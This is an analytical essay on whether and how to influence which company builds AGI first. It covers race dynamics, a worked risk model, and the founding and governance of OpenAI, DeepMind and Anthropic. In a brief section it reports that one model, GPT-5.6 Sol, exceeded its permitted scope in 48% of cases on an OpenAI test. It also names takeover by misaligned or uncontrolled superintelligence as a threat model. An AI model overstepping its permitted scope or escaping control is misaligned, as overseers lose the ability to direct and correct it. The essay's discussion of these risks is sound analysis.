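# Influencing Which Developer Builds AGI First: Changing Developers' Values or Slowing the Less Careful

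## Why it may matter which developer builds AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some people worried about its dangers try to influence which company succeeds first. Some start AI companies, or join existing ones to change how those companies behave. Others try to slow the developers they trust least, or press for all developers to slow down together. Most of these efforts assume that the outcome depends a good deal on who builds AGI first.

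A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The leading developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match the leader's current capability. The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance involved in making a model safe. A company six months ahead can spend four extra months on safety work and still be first, but a company three weeks ahead cannot unless its rivals spend that time too.

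Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to trade safety for speed. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count an actor as racing when its AI decisions aim mainly at reaching AGI first. Such an actor avoids anything that would slow its own work, including self-imposed rules, and tries to slow its competitors. So slowing a rival can be a safety measure or a racing move, and the rival may not be able to tell which.

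### Careful developers and aligned models

A careful developer is one that is likely to accept delays and higher costs for the sake of safety, and to use powerful AI for broad benefit. Even a careful developer may fail to build an aligned model, meaning one that reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, because nobody yet has a method that dependably works.

Two models from the same company can behave very differently, even if the company's intentions for them were presumably much the same. For the launch described in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is only one test, designed by the developer itself, and a score of zero doesn't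 show that Astra is aligned in general.

Even a company that wants power for itself could build a perfectly aligned model, which would then help it get that power. A developer's good intentions protect against this kind of misuse much better than against technical failure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, stress that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could escape human control and become dominant itself. It would then hardly matter which developer had won the race.

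### Reasons for caring who is first

The most direct reason is that some developers take more care than others before deployment. A careful developer is more likely to run demanding safety tests and to hold back a model that fails them. This only helps if the tests can detect the danger and the developer has enough of a lead, or enough nerve, to act on the results.

People also care about how the winner would use its power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the usual reasoning. AGI could automate most or all labor. Large numbers of AGI systems working together could then speed up technological and economic progress, and a large enough lead in these areas becomes a military advantage. Whoever controls the systems might take control over everyone else. The argument is usually about countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, have both said that democracies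 should reach AGI before authoritarian states do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country could want to win purely out of self-interest. To argue that a country's or a company's victory would be good for the world, one has to add that it would use the power much better than the loser would have.

The first developer to build AGI may also set an example for others. If it tests its AGI thoroughly and shares its safety methods, later developers may copy it, and governments may come to treat its practices as the minimum standard. This seems the weakest reason for caring who is first, since a company can set an example by finishing second, or years before AGI exists. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument about power, because a winner that could dominate everyone else would have few independent rivals left to follow its example.

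Some dangers depend less on the winning developer's character. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Besides takeover by misaligned AGI and misuse of aligned AGI, they include a war started to stop a rival from getting AGI, a cascade of social disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI through competition. A careful winner might reduce some of these risks, but such a war could break out before anyone had built AGI.

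### Where the idea of a decisive first mover comes from

The argument about power draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough to allow "complete world domination". A single project's chance of gaining one depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. AI models might start building better AI models, which in turn build better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If this takes weeks, a project a few months ahead could finish before its nearest rival had begun, but if it takes many years, rivals have time to copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows.

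Critics doubt the later steps as well. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. They also cite other analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Losing the race is much less frightening if the winner has no decisive advantage because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the losers could jointly resist the winner and might catch up in time.

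### A worked example

Suppose two developers are equally likely to build AGI first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one is first and 40% if the less careful one is. The total risk is the average of the two, 25%. These numbers are invented, but they let us compare changing the less careful developer's values with slowing it down.

| What happens to the less careful developer | Its chance of being first | Its risk if first | Total risk |
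|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Its values or practices improve | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| It slows down | 30% | 40% | 19% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 16% |

The general formula is short. Let *p* be the chance that the less careful developer is first, *b* its risk, and *a* the careful developer's risk. Then:

total risk = *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Shifting some of the chance of being first to the careful developer reduces total risk by the amount shifted times the gap in risk between the developers, *b* − *a*. Here that is 20% × 30%, or 6 percentage points. Reducing the less careful developer's risk lowers the total by that reduction times *p*, its chance of being first. Here that is 10% × 50%, or 5 points. The benefit of slowing the less careful developer is therefore proportional to the gap, and the benefit of changing its values is proportional to its chance of being first.

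Each strategy therefore makes the other less valuable. Slowing the less careful developer lowers the overall risk by 4 points instead of 6 if that developer has already improved, and improving it lowers the overall risk by 3 points instead of 5 if it has already been slowed. If its risk had fallen to 10%, slowing it would not lower the overall risk at all. However, slowing it makes work inside the careful developer more valuable, because the careful developer is then first 70% of the time.

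Slowing lowers the overall risk by 6 points and making the developer safer lowers it by 5, but this doesn't show that slowing is the better option, because nobody knows whether cutting a company's chance of being first by 20 points is easier than cutting its risk by 10. Slowing also depends more on judging the developers correctly. If both actually carry a 25% risk, slowing one achieves nothing, and if the supposedly careless one is the safer of the two, slowing it does harm. Making a developer safer helps even if one has misjudged how it compares with its rival, as long as it has some chance of being first.

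With more than two developers, the effect of slowing one depends on which of the others becomes more likely to be first. Suppose a third company carries a 50% risk. If that company gains all 20 points taken from the 40% developer's chance of being first, total risk *rises* by 2 points. Slowing everyone equally doesn't change who is likely to be first, so it helps only if the extra time makes the developers safer. In the two-developer case, a delay that cut both risks by a fifth, to 8% and 32%, would lower the total to 20%.

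The calculation leaves out how rivals react. If the slowed developer became less careful in trying to catch up, and its risk rose from 40% to 60%, the gain from slowing it would disappear.

It also treats the danger as over once somebody has built AGI, which depends on the first mover being decisive. If instead being first gives no lasting power, both developers eventually build AGI, and each runs an independent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.6), or 46%, whichever goes first. Slowing the less careful developer would then only postpone its risk, unless it or the rest of the world used the delay well. Cutting that developer's risk to 30% would still lower the total to 37%. The case for slowing one particular developer therefore depends much more on the first AGI being decisive than the case for changing that developer's values does.

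### Who is ahead in December 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second. Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with 61 points on November 18 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

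The order of these three companies changed three times in three weeks that autumn. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index on October 27, Anthropic led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI with 57 and Google with 50. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google rose from third to first a day later with 59 points, though only selected users could try the model. By November 10, when LeMagIT published *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), Anthropic had retaken the lead. OpenAI passed Google for second place on November 17, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

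Google's lead over Anthropic had lasted about two weeks at most, and its lead over OpenAI 20 days. Those intervals reflect release schedules as much as ability, and no public ranking covers models that companies keep to themselves. Still, such short leads leave a leader little room to take on a large alignment tax alone.

They also give reason to doubt any estimate of *p*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) recounts that when Google returned to the top three in late September, it had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its lighter Flash class. The new model scored 23 points higher than Google's previous model above that class. An estimate of Google's chances based on its August ranking would probably have been too low.

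The leader also depends on the test. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On an index from the research group Epoch AI, Astra was ahead by 166 to 164 because of its mathematics results (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on the benchmark used in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Even within the Artificial Analysis index, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine evaluations in October, including a Chinese model 12 points behind the overall leader.

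### "First" as a period

Because abilities are this uneven, there may never be a day when one developer clearly has AGI and the others do not. Definitions of AGI also differ. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, whereas Rendall and colleagues require this only for most cognitive tasks, and they note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Several companies could also lead at once during an "AGI era", the term OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly used on a call when he said GPT-6 Astra might be the start of one (李, 2026, relaying press reports in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*).

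Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the dangers are spread out too, since catastrophe could come at different stages of AI development, including long after the first AGI. On this view, a developer's chance of being "first" means its chance of leading when a dangerous decision comes up, such as whether to let AI models run AI research with little supervision. Such decisions could come up many times, at more than one company. Keeping one careful developer narrowly ahead would then achieve less than the two-developer example suggests, and the conduct of the second and third companies would matter more.

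Fast recursive self-improvement is the main exception. If AI research sped up so sharply that a lead of a few weeks became too large for any rival to close, it could matter a great deal which developer happened to be ahead when the acceleration began, and in the autumn of 2026 that would have varied from week to week.

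## Build a careful developer and keep it at the front

The most direct way to raise the chance that a careful developer builds AGI first is to found, fund or work for one. The case for doing so is strongest if someone will build AGI regardless of what people worried about its risks do, and if the leading companies are not careful enough. Staying out would then leave AGI to those companies. A careful newcomer has some chance of building it first, and even if it doesn't, it can develop safety measures for its rivals to copy.

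Three of the leading developers began at least partly as attempts to put AGI in better hands.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had already written about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Few other companies were trying to build AGI then, so the founders had no particular rival to keep it from. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for the founding of OpenAI.

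The emails of OpenAI's founders support this. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to it. A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it for the good of the world. By November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity.

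Musk told a similar story in court eleven years later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he testified Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with no counterbalance. According to Fortune (2026), he also traced OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favors his own species. His memories deserve some suspicion because he was a litigant, but his emails from the time show the same fear. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

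OpenAI was in a bidding war from its first day. On the morning of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk later advised his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. If every company follows that advice, they will all move faster than the actual competition requires.

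As early as January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI research away could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, partly agreed. He replied that if AI began improving itself very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore publish less as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything until then would help with recruitment.

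### How the counterweight became a contender

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a counterweight to Google would need billions of dollars. They had set out to stop Google from winning the race to AGI, but now they planned to win it themselves. In a July memo that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Sutskever wrote that building safe AGI required OpenAI to have the best AI results every year. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

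Two years after agreeing on OpenAI's mission, the founders decided to create a for-profit company but fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that September that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one at Google, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI.

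Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit.

Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise to serve the public, so the case settles very little about whether a founding mission can bind a company. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal, though the judge suggested he would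 have difficulty because whether he sued too late was a question of fact.

### Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with several other former OpenAI employees. Amodei (2026) explains why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on what developers do, such as how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. The odds are therefore not fixed. On this view, a company that did these things well could make other companies' models safer too, and the overall risk would be lower than if the company did not exist.

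Amodei's claim is more ambitious than Altman's in 2015. Altman needed only to believe that OpenAI would be a better winner than Google. Amodei's argument could succeed even if Anthropic doesn't build AGI first, but it depends on rivals responding in the right way.

### What a careful developer can do that outsiders cannot

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the general argument in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He compared four ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, one of which was "successful-but-careful AI projects". He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic.

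He argued that even a moderately competitive careful company would do some good. It could earn a lot of money and spend some of it on alignment research. It could try out ways of governing itself and protecting its models from theft, which other companies would find much easier to copy than to invent. People worried about AI could gain experience and credibility there, then take both to other companies or into government.

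A lead of several months would be far more useful. The company could use its most capable models for alignment research before anyone else had models as good. If that research failed, the same models could help demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to persuade others to stop. The public leads of autumn 2026 lasted weeks, so this part of the argument currently depends on companies having longer leads that they keep private, or on AI research speeding up enough that weeks suffice.

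By 2025 Karnofsky put more weight on what a company can do without a lead. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says he is most excited about making safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It took effort to get them working and more work to make them cheap. A frontier company can also tell the world how people use powerful models and how those models behave.

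Some of this can be done without owning a frontier company. Outside researchers can study published models and draft standards, and Anthropic has begun giving embedded evaluators access similar to its employees'. It is much harder to find out from outside what drawbacks a safeguard has in a heavily used product. Karnofsky describes taking a rough idea, discovering a hundred ways it breaks, and fixing them one by one. The chance to do this kind of work seems to me the best reason for safety researchers to join such a company, and it doesn't require the company to be first.

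Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the most reckless frontier company might determine the outcome however well the others behave. For example, someone seeking help with a biological weapon could look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins, much as police generally contain criminals even though they have to obey more rules. But he said there would be a problem if the less responsible companies were not behind. So his argument for exporting safety measures still depends on careful companies being near the front.

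This strategy also depends on the company being as careful as it appears. Karnofsky called helping AI companies the "trickiest and highest-downside" option on his list and knew of no failsafe way to judge their leaders. He noted that until models are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company can always argue that it must move fast now to do good later.

### The Race to the Top

Anthropic calls its effort to get rivals to copy safety practices the "Race to the Top". As Amodei describes it, Anthropic first publishes a safety method or adopts a responsible practice. Other companies can use a published method directly, while a practice spreads through hiring. Some candidates choose Anthropic because of the practice, and Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the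 practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

The last part concerns policy. Anthropic publishes detailed risk analyses and argues for regulation, and Amodei hopes this work will improve public oversight. Karnofsky's playbook suggests how voluntary practices could become law. A few companies could adopt a standard, and auditors and test designers would gain experience with it. A government that later decided to regulate might then hire those people and copy their framework.

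Amodei says the Race to the Top aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he admits to "a real tension", because being ahead gives a company more power to improve its rivals' practices while also speeding up the whole field.

The evidence that the mechanism works comes mostly from the people running it. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, but he doesn't name the practices that spread this way or the companies that copied them. Karnofsky gives better examples: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and constitutional AI, which trains it on written principles. Both have spread widely, but he acknowledges that some people argue this happened because they made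 AI more useful. In that case, competition for profit would have been enough to spread them.

This suggests a limit to the approach. Companies will copy a measure that costs little or attracts customers, but a six-month delay before release is expensive and doesn't attract customers. Some companies may also care less about their reputation for safety. Wiblin pointed out that xAI was still operating and apparently hiring after its model Grok had called itself Hitler. Karnofsky answered that even xAI had a written safety policy and took some safety measures, which is true but only a modest success.

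### Whether careful newcomers speed up the race

The main objection is that every new careful developer is also a new competitor. It attracts money and talented people to AI, puts more competitive pressure on existing companies, and gains its own reasons to oppose a slowdown.

A variation on the earlier worked example shows how much harm a newcomer would have to do to outweigh its benefits. Suppose the existing developers carry a 40% risk of catastrophe and a newcomer carries 10%. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being first, total risk falls to 30%. If its arrival makes the others hurry, their risk would have to rise from 40% to 55% to cancel the gain. If competition also pushed the newcomer's own risk up to 25%, a rise in the others' risk to 47.5% would be enough.

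More generally, let *q* be the newcomer's chance of being first and *g* the original gap in risk between it and the others. If its own risk stays the same, founding it lowers total risk only if:

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × the rise in the others' risk

A careful company that falls far behind has a *q* close to zero, so almost any extra haste it causes among the leaders is a net loss, unless they also copy its safety measures. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, made a similar point in January 2018. He wrote to Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at greater scale.

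This had already begun to happen by July 2017, when Sutskever reported that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms in its "parkour" work, in which simulated bodies learned to run and jump over obstacles. The number of competitors grew as well. OpenAI was meant to balance Google, and people who left or fell out with OpenAI later founded two more mission-driven developers, Anthropic and xAI, though they might have started AI companies anyway.

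The evidence that careful developers come to oppose slowdowns is more mixed. A company that needs investors has a reason not to tell them that its industry should stop. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Yet in the same essay he asks for laws that would limit the pace of development, and Karnofsky says that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause. Support for such laws is an imperfect test of Anthropic's sincerity, since a rule that slowed everyone equally would also protect whoever was ahead. Anthropic's support would be more convincing if the rule were likely to keep it out of first place.

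### Would others have advanced anyway?

The usual reply is that AI would have advanced at nearly the same speed without the careful developers. Karnofsky disagrees with the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to do so alone. He thinks too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He says Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out. He expects that even if everyone who shares his worries left AI development, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent.

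No one can test this directly. Google clearly had the means to continue without OpenAI. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that the Google Brain team had about 100,000 graphics processors, compared with OpenAI's 600. But Google might have progressed more slowly without OpenAI, since the parkour case is direct evidence that OpenAI's work was useful to DeepMind.

Insiders have also been poor judges of how much one company matters. In December 2018 Musk said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%". OpenAI did then raise far more money, and four years later it released ChatGPT, which made it a global leader in AI. Karnofsky's estimate of a slight slowdown is more cautious than Musk's, but it is also a personal judgment by someone with a large stake in the answer.

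Rankings are a crude measure of Anthropic's direct effect. In late October 2026, removing its models from the Artificial Analysis index would have lowered the public frontier by one point. This leaves out the effect that matters most to critics, which is how much sooner OpenAI and Google built and released their own models because Anthropic was competing with them. An earlier release also doesn't bring AGI closer by the same amount, since a company can continue research while it holds a product back.

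The reply was probably weaker in 2015 than it is now. There were only one or two serious AGI projects then, so another well-funded one could change the pace a good deal. Now that several rich companies are within weeks of each other, adding or removing one probably changes it less. So founding OpenAI may have been a mistake even if working at a careful developer today is not, and people who regret the earlier decision can't undo it by leaving the field.

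### Whether the careful developer has to lead

In his 2023 playbook, Karnofsky argued that a careful company could avoid having much effect on the speed of AI "simply by not releasing anything that's more advanced" than what its rivals had already released. He thought it could still make large profits. Anthropic no longer meets that condition because it now has the top-ranked public model. Critics can therefore accept much of Karnofsky's argument and still object to what Anthropic does.

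The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on December 2. He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety, and that it draws others into both. He credits Amodei with admitting this, but Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, not that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's "top" still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals could copy all of Anthropic's practices and remain unsafe, while the field would still speed up.

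He likes that recruits tell other companies about good practices. His one reservation is that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think the company wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts talent. More importantly, he argues that Anthropic could compete on safety from second place or while tied for first. Amodei himself says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

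How much less is crucial, but Amodei gives no estimate. Recruits could still praise a company whose model ranked second, and Anthropic could still publish its methods and lobby for laws. It would probably lose some revenue and some appeal to researchers who want to work on the best models. If it really fell behind, it would also lose the chance to use a lead for safety research. But it could keep its strongest models for internal research and release only what rivals had already matched. That would preserve the chance and put less pressure on competitors to release early. Anyone defending Anthropic's place at the top of the public rankings needs to explain why releasing only what rivals had matched wouldn't be enough.

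## Change the values of developers that already lead

Someone who worries about AI but doesn't want to add another competitor can try to make the existing leaders more careful. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, influence is most valuable at a company that is near the front and has a lot of room to improve. The hard part is identifying the people and pressures that determine what a company does, and then influencing them.

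### What a developer's values consist of

People within a company hold different beliefs. Whether the company delays a risky model depends on what a few leaders think, who has the authority to overrule or replace them, what the staff will accept, and what the company would lose by delaying.

Leaders can change a company's direction quickly, as OpenAI's did in 2017 when they decided to try to win the race to AGI themselves. Formal authority matters most when the leaders and their board disagree. Staff matter because researchers with rare skills can leave for a rival.

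Money limits what even a sincere leader can do. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, as part of roughly $900 billion in longer-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic raised by listing its shares in November would cover the first year, so it could probably survive a delay of some months, but it might not survive one of several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a message to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

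### Money for a board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended much more on this partnership than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

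Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with an organization that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

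Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be safer. By the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. But the board seat doesn't explain the change, because Ilya Sutskever had already argued for more secrecy in January 2016.

The 2017 blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* argued that OpenAI didn't much need Open Philanthropy's money and was really getting an endorsement from a prominent funder of AI safety. According to the post, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Personal ties made the endorsement harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical questions and shared a house with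 Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties probably help a director get a hearing, but they make it harder to judge a company independently.

The sum also gave Karnofsky little financial leverage, since $10 million a year was small compared with the billions that OpenAI's leaders soon wanted. While he was on the board, OpenAI created its for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

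Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. No public example of one exists. Karnofsky may still have had some effect, because a director can persuade colleagues to take a danger seriously without leaving a record of it. But $30 million is a lot to pay for an effect that nobody outside OpenAI can detect, and the grant publicly endorsed OpenAI from the first day.

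### The removal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. In November 2023 the board had six members: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner and two other outsiders, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. OpenAI's investors had no vote on the board.

On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for his return. Four days after his dismissal, Altman agreed on terms to come back. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

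The two sides still disagree about what happened. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented events, and had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Altman has called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the directors had removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had acted within their authority, but that his conduct had not required his removal.

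If WilmerHale is right, this wasn't a direct test of whether a board can stop a company from acting dangerously. Toner's account blurs the line between trust and safety, since a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what it hears about it. Either way, a board that tried to halt a dangerous project could face the same resistance.

OpenAI's directors gave in because they might otherwise have governed a company with almost no employees, not because a court or shareholder vote overruled them. Letting the company collapse wouldn't have stopped the work, because much of the staff could have continued it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority.

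But the board also weakened its own position by giving the staff very little explanation. Employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A board that could show employees alarming test results and had prepared a successor they respected might do better. The 2023 vote changed who ran OpenAI for less than a week. Its more lasting effect was that three of the directors who had tried to use the board's power lost their seats.

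### Investors who care about safety

An investor can try to influence a developer without joining its board. The best-known example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists him among the company's early investors.

Two main arguments support buying such a stake. It may replace money from someone who doesn't care about safety, and it gives the investor a chance to talk to the founders while the company is small and their plans can still change. The first argument is weak when a company has more willing investors than it needs, because an extra investor then mostly adds capital and prestige. The second depends on the founders continuing to listen. DeepMind's early investors also stopped being shareholders when Google bought the company.

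There is no public example of Tallinn's money changing a decision about a model at either company. The money probably had more effect on whether Anthropic got started than on what the company did afterwards. If so, it is as much an example of founding careful developers as of changing the values of existing ones.

Buying shares in Anthropic today would give the buyer almost no influence. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, yet Zinner reports that neither can vote its shares on general matters. Members of the public can buy voting shares, but together those shares carry only 49.9% of the general vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other 50.1% through a single special share. This protects the founders from shareholders who want more caution as much as from those who want faster profits.

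### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave people with no financial interest in it the power to choose most of its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who own no shares in the company. The trust itself holds one special share with no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, in practice four of the seven directors. The founders' special share is enough to elect the other three.

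The trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They also receive advance notice of some important board decisions. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, call the trust a "purpose trust", meaning that the trustees must serve a purpose, in this case the company's mission, rather than particular beneficiaries.

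The trust doesn't approve models itself. If the trustees thought a release was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or elect new directors who would. That might take longer than the few weeks that now separate the leading companies' releases.

The trust's majority on the board has also been fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board in early October, before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him and the other two directors chosen by shareholders until somebody filled the seat.

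A larger weakness is that a large enough majority of shareholders can amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, as Morley and colleagues acknowledge. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, they could do so within the rules, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff and chief executive did when they defeated their board in 2023.

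There is good reason for some kind of override, because trustees who appoint their own successors could become foolish or corrupt, and nobody could otherwise remove them. But loops noted in October that the trust agreement was not public, which made it hard for outsiders to tell how independent the trustees were.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of them is known for alignment research. They could still insist on a delay, and may find that easier because their careers don't depend on AI. But they would rely heavily on Anthropic's researchers and outside evaluators to know when a delay was necessary.

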